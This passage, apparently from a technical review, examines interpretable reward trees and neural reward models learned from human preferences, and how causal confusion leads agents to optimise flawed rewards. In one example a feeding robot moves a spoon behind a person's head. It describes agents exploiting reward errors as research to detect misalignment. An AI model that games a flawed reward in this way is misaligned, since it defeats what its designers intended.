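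The Beam Rider tree trained without the penalty contains a more obvious contradiction. Its root sends a frame left if the agent hits an enemy ship and right if it misses. The next node on the left gives a reward of 1 if a hit seems imminent, but 0 if the frame shows the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the agent loses a life, and the tree apparently learned to treat every yellow flash as a bad sign. The tree trained with the penalty had a similar fault.

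The Beam Rider agents often never fired, and Kalra and Brown attribute this passive play to this misaligned reward. But the same node gives the full reward for being about to hit an enemy, which should encourage firing. Another possible cause is that all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can collect more just by surviving longer. Agents trained on T-REX played the same way, and the researchers had no way to identify that problem in the network before training agents on it. One could test whether the yellow flash is responsible in the trees by raising its leaf reward by hand and retraining the agents.

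### The same errors in neural networks

Causal confusion is not specific to trees. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it systematically in neural reward models, and Brown, of the soft-tree papers, was one of the researchers. They use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts new preference labels well but produces poor behaviour when an agent optimizes it. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained a network on 52,326 labels computed from a true reward:

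| Task | Correct on new labels | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor agents also scored higher under the learned rewards than the agents trained on the true reward did. In the reaching task, they scored 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the others. They had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and their poor performance came from errors in that reward.

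In the feeding task, most recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth was as good a guide as the distance. Both are 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth, but when it is 20 centimetres behind, the distance is 20 and the signed difference is −20. A reward that increases as the signed difference falls is therefore highest behind the head, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. An axis-aligned tree would show this error as a high-reward leaf bounded on one side of the mouth but not the other. The Chase tree similarly lacks a lower boundary on distance.

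Misidentification and silent misalignment differ in whether the agent normally reaches states where the learned reward is wrong. In the robot tasks, optimizing the reward drove the agent into such states, which were unlike the training data, so ordinary tests exposed the problem. The CartPole agents stayed in states where pole angle was a sufficient guide, so only an unusual start exposed it.

Tien and colleagues also show that neural networks can be partly inspected. They used saliency maps, which show how the reward responds to small changes in each feature. In the reaching task, the reward increased as the arm moved away from the target along one axis. It also increased with one of the velocities, which explains why an agent that folded its arm and spun did so well. To see which of these responses mattered, the researchers also plotted how much each feature varied during a trajectory of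 the trained agent, whereas the rules of a small tree can be read without an agent.

Removing the irrelevant features from the reaching task greatly improved the agents, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. This suggests that a designer who finds an irrelevant feature in a reward tree could improve the agent by deleting that feature from the input and fitting the tree again. In RoboCar, for instance, the designer could remove the vertical position, which the true reward doesn't use.

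*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, 2022), a workshop version of the study, also found that larger reward models were more vulnerable. Bewley and colleagues cite this as a reason to prune their trees. The trees discussed here show that causal confusion can still occur in a small model when the data allow it. Kalra and Brown suggest converting neural reward models with known faults into reward trees so that people can read them, but leave this to future work.

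### Later remedies

Tien and colleagues recommend varied data and repeated rounds of questions, and later researchers have developed this idea. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), Chen, Toyer and Shkurti call causal confusion in reward learning "reward confusion". They built a small benchmark for it and reduced it by combining the model's uncertainty, the transitivity of preferences (if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C) and carefully chosen new questions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses the same problem in reward models for language models, which can learn to reward the length or style of an answer.

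*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead asks raters for a reason with each label. In its main example, a robot should pick up the larger of two boxes, but in the training data the large box is always red and the small one always blue. The reward model represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, and a frozen language model converts the stated reason into a direction in the same space. The method splits each trajectory's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder.

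In a simplified example, suppose the model gives the large box 2 points for size and the small one 1, and red 3 points and blue 0. The large red box beats the small blue one by 5 to 1, which fits the label, but a small red box also beats a large blue one by 4 to 2. If the reason given for the label is "it picks up the large box", training has to fit the label using the size points alone and pushes the difference in colour points towards zero. Without the colour points, the large blue box wins by 2 to 1. A less strict version of the method only requires the difference in size points to outweigh the difference in colour points. In the reported experiments, the method improved reward accuracy under changed conditions by up to 1.5 times and agents' performance on new tasks by up to 2 times.

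Asking people to give reasons for their preferences might suit axis-aligned trees particularly well, because a reason could name the feature that the next test should use. In RoboCar, a participant who explained that the car got stuck on an obstacle would have pointed to the contact feature that the tree left out. Neither Bewley and Lecue nor Kalra and Brown collected reasons with their labels.

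## Errors that a readable tree can hide

Most of the faults found so far were noticed because a rule looked odd, such as the reward for facing away from the goal. But a faulty tree can also look sensible. The landing tree from the first section, for example, gives −0.5 per timestep at a height of 1 metre or more, −2 to a craft that is low and fast, and +1 to one that is low and slow.

### Missing rules

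A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing in the tree prompts the reader to think of it. Suppose the craft should land on a pad, and in every recorded flight it came down within two metres of it. The pad's importance can't be learned from labels on these flights, so the tree never tests the craft's position, and a craft standing in a ditch 50 metres away earns +1 per timestep. This tree is identical to one fitted to the labels of a rater who doesn't care where the craft lands.

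*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in learning from demonstrations. A person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration depends, for each feature, on how much the person values it multiplied by how carefully they attended to it. If the care given to a feature is zero, every possible value of that feature fits the demonstrations equally well.

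Their program looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then names those features to the person and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulated tabletop task and a study with a real robot arm, these targeted questions recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or passive data collection. Their rewards are linear formulas rather than trees, and the program can only ask about features on its list.

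When a tree is learned from comparisons, a feature that hardly varies between the compared trajectories is a warning sign that a test may be missing. A designer can list the task's requirements before looking at the tree, then check each one the tree doesn't test. For the landing pad, the designer would construct two flights that differ only in where the craft lands. The tree gives them equal returns because it doesn't test landing position. If a rater clearly prefers one flight, that single label shows the test is missing.

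Pruning can also remove a rule that the labels support. Bewley and colleagues' setting appears to require a leaf to correct five labels out of 1,000 to be kept. A leaf for a hazard that decides only three comparisons would then be pruned however serious the hazard is, because the labels record which flight is better but not how bad the worse one is. The designer can keep a list of the pruned tests and search it for hazards.

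### Averages over unlike states

A leaf's single reward can also average over states that the rater values very differently. Suppose the "low and slow" leaf contains 100 timesteps. In 90 of them the craft stands upright, which the rater values at +1.2, and in the other ten it lies on its side, which the rater values at −0.8. The average is +1, the same as if the rater valued every timestep at +1.

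The average also depends on how often each state occurred in the data, and an agent can visit those states in different proportions. If it spends 60% of its time in this leaf lying on its side, the true average falls to 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, but the agent still collects +1 per timestep.

Bewley and Lecue store the variance of the credits in each leaf. High variance is a useful warning, but low variance is weak evidence that the leaf's timesteps are equally good, because every timestep gets an equal share of its trajectory's score. For example, if all the recorded flights score about the same and each is tipped over for a tenth of its time in the leaf, the variance is close to zero. A better check is to sort the leaf's timesteps by a feature that the path to the leaf doesn't test, here the tilt, and ask a rater to compare timesteps from the two ends.

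### Features that stand in for others

Bewley and colleagues give their trees for flying tasks 30 features, including the straight-line distance to the other aircraft and the horizontal distance. These are equal when the two aircraft fly at the same altitude, so labels on such flights support a test on either one equally well. If the algorithm picks the horizontal distance, the tree treats an aircraft that is 30 units away horizontally and 40 units too high as 30 units away, although the real distance is 50. A reader who sees a reasonable rule about distance may not ask which distance it uses.

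People can also misread a feature's name. Without the definitions, a reader would probably think the Chase tree's penalty on positive closing speed applies to approaching, when it applies to moving away.

To look for proxy features, a designer can delete a feature and refit the tree. If the loss barely changes, another feature carries nearly the same information, and the labels don't determine which one matters. To find out, the designer needs labels on trajectories where the two features disagree.

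### A drawing of one reward and an agent trained on another

The reader of a soft tree usually looks at a diagram of yes-or-no decisions, but the agent may have trained on the average over all leaves. The discretization results showed that the two can differ considerably. The diagram can also make a node look more important than it is. For example, the two lower nodes of the Breakout tree trained with the balance penalty route every frame almost identically, and the small differences in routing change the soft reward by at most 0.001. A reader who compares the extreme frames at either node is interpreting a difference that had almost no effect on the agent.

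Comparing the soft reward with the reward of the most probable leaf on a few hundred recorded states would show where the diagram is misleading.

### Why a leaf value means little alone

A reader may take +1 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval. But for trajectories of equal length, adding a constant to every leaf changes no preference, so the sign carries no information about the labels. Here is a second tree for the landing craft. It tests speed first and then height on both branches, and has four leaves: 3 for fast and high, 0 for fast and low, 3 for slow and high, and 6 for slow and low. The table compares it with the original tree on three six-step flights:

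| Flight | High | Low and fast | Low and slow | Return, original tree | Return, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard landing | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 21 |
| Gentle landing | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| Hovering | 6 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 18 |

Every six-step return under the second tree is twice the original return plus 24, so the two trees rank all such flights alike. Their predictions differ only in certainty, because the second tree doubles the gaps between returns. Yet the second tree has a different root and an extra leaf, and it seems to reward being in the air. If an episode ended at touchdown, the tree would in fact reward staying in the air, because the agent could collect 3 per timestep by never landing.

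The labels do not constrain some leaf values. If every recorded flight spends exactly three timesteps above one metre, the "high" leaf adds the same amount to every return, and −0.5 and −50 fit the labels equally well. Uniform credit assignment still produces an ordinary-looking average for this leaf. Such leaves can be found by counting the timesteps each trajectory spends in each leaf and checking which leaves have counts that never differ within a labelled pair.

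Reward shaping changes the leaf values in another way. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policy stays the same if one adds the discounted change in a potential, which is any fixed function of the state. Suppose a robot moves through four cells to a goal in the last one, gets a reward of 1 on arrival, and discounts later rewards by 0.9 per step. The potentials of the four cells are 0, 2, 1 and 0:

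| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Cell 3 to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The discounted total is 1.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 + 0 = 0.81, the same as the original 0.81 × 1, even though the new rewards penalize approaching the goal and give nothing for reaching it. Stopping in cell 2 doesn't help, because each step there has a reward of −0.2 and the total shrinks towards the original 0.

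However, shaping can change the predicted preferences. A three-step clip in which the robot moves to cell 2 and stays there has an undiscounted return of 1.4, while the clip that reaches the goal has 0.7. This reward would predict the wrong preference for this pair but still lead to the right policy.

A tree can represent potential-based shaping terms only if its features describe changes between states, as some of Bewley and colleagues' features do. For example, the Chase tree's penalty on positive closing speed roughly amounts to shaping with the negative distance as the potential, which may be how this extra rule helps the agent. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), Jenner and Gleave propose converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before people inspect it.

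### Other trees that fit as well

Greedy tree growth is unstable when two tests nearly tie at the root, because the choice between them affects every test below. Suppose a first test on height predicts 212 labels correctly and a first test on speed predicts 211. If a rater reverses one label that only the height test predicted correctly, the scores become 211 and 212. The algorithm then puts speed at the root and chooses every later test on data that has been split differently.

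Bewley and Lecue found their procedure significantly more robust to small changes in the data than the alternatives they tried, but they give no figures. A designer can measure how stable a tree is by drawing trajectories at random with replacement, keeping the preference labels between the drawn trajectories, and refitting the tree, perhaps 50 times. A rule that appears in 48 of the trees deserves more confidence than one that appears in 20.

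Two trees for the same task can also differ. In Kalra and Brown's four-digit gridworld, the root of the tree with weighted-sum nodes separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. In the tree with convolutional nodes, the lower nodes separated 1s from 3s and 0s from 2s, so the root must have separated 1s and 3s from 0s and 2s. The paper's description of that root puts the 3s on both sides, which is probably a slip, but it shows how easily a written description of a tree can be wrong.

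Many different models can have similar accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lists every small classification tree whose penalized error is close to the best. A designer could use such a list to see which rules all the good trees share.

A classification tree's errors can be counted leaf by leaf. Nobody appears to have made such a count for reward trees, and the method wouldn't transfer directly, because whether a reward tree predicts a preference correctly depends on all the leaves that the two trajectories visit.

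### Can a soft tree expose misalignment before training?

Kalra and Brown argue that their trees let people see misalignment before running reinforcement learning. But in their CartPole example they already knew which boundary to look for, so it shows only that someone who knows the fault can find it in the tree.

On Atari, the two frames shown for each node come from the ends of its sorted row and can be unrepresentative. If a node's weighted sum is 5 for a yellow flash plus 1 for each enemy on the screen, and flashes occur in 1% of frames, the top frame will probably show a flash. In the other 99% of frames, routing depends on the number of enemies. Frames from the middle of the row, near a routing probability of 0.5, would better show where the decision changes. Deeper trees are even harder to read, as Kalra and Brown found with the ten-digit tree.

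Kalra and Brown can reply that the neural networks showed no comparable warning sign. This reply has some force, because even a mistaken suspicion is useful if it is easy to test.

But the comparison between the tree and the network was uneven. The CartPole reward depends on only two numbers, cart position and pole angle, so anyone could have plotted the network's output over them and seen the same missing boundary. The paper reports no such plot. A reward learned from images can't be plotted this way, and in that case a tree with a few nodes does offer something the network lacks. Whether this is enough to find an unknown fault is untested.

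### What people have managed to read

User studies have mostly tested whether people can follow a model rather than whether they can find its mistakes. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports a study in which 15 people each received a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network, all trained to balance the pole in CartPole. They had to work out what the agent would do in five states for each model. They rated the tree and the list significantly easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

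The network was a simplified version with binary weights, and participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up on it. The study doesn't report how often the answers were right. These trees also chose actions directly, whereas someone reading a reward tree must also work out which behaviour collects the most reward over time.

Understanding of a reward is harder to test, and *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that there was no comprehensive way to assess it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested 124 people on how well they understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, bars that predicted future rewards by type, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

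Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a wide range of reward explanations in scenarios of varying complexity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared decision trees with several other types of explanation in teams of people and agents, and highlighted the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. For a reward tree, a counterfactual explanation might be "at 0.4 metres per second, this timestep would have earned +1 instead of −2".

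The most direct evidence on finding mistakes comes from outside reinforcement learning and is discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices using a linear model. People who saw a clear model with few features could predict its output better. But people who saw a model's inner workings were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

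More recent work gives people help other than a readable model. In a 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners chose better reward functions when they had an alignment score. In Merker and colleagues' study, people gave more informative demonstrations when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about than when they got no guidance or only watched the robot. This suggests that a reward tree might be more useful if a program also listed the features missing from the tree.

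A blind test of reward trees would include some trees with planted faults, either wrong or missing rules, and some without. Readers would know the task but not the true reward or how the data were collected. Before anyone trained an agent, they would record whether each tree was faulty and, if so, name a state it rewarded wrongly. Other groups would have the same amount of time with either a neural network, shown with plots and saliency maps, or only a summary of the data. With 20 trees, half of them faulty, a reader who guessed would have about a 2% chance of judging 15 or more correctly. The experimenters would also have to count false alarms, since a reader could catch every faulty tree by calling all 20 faulty.
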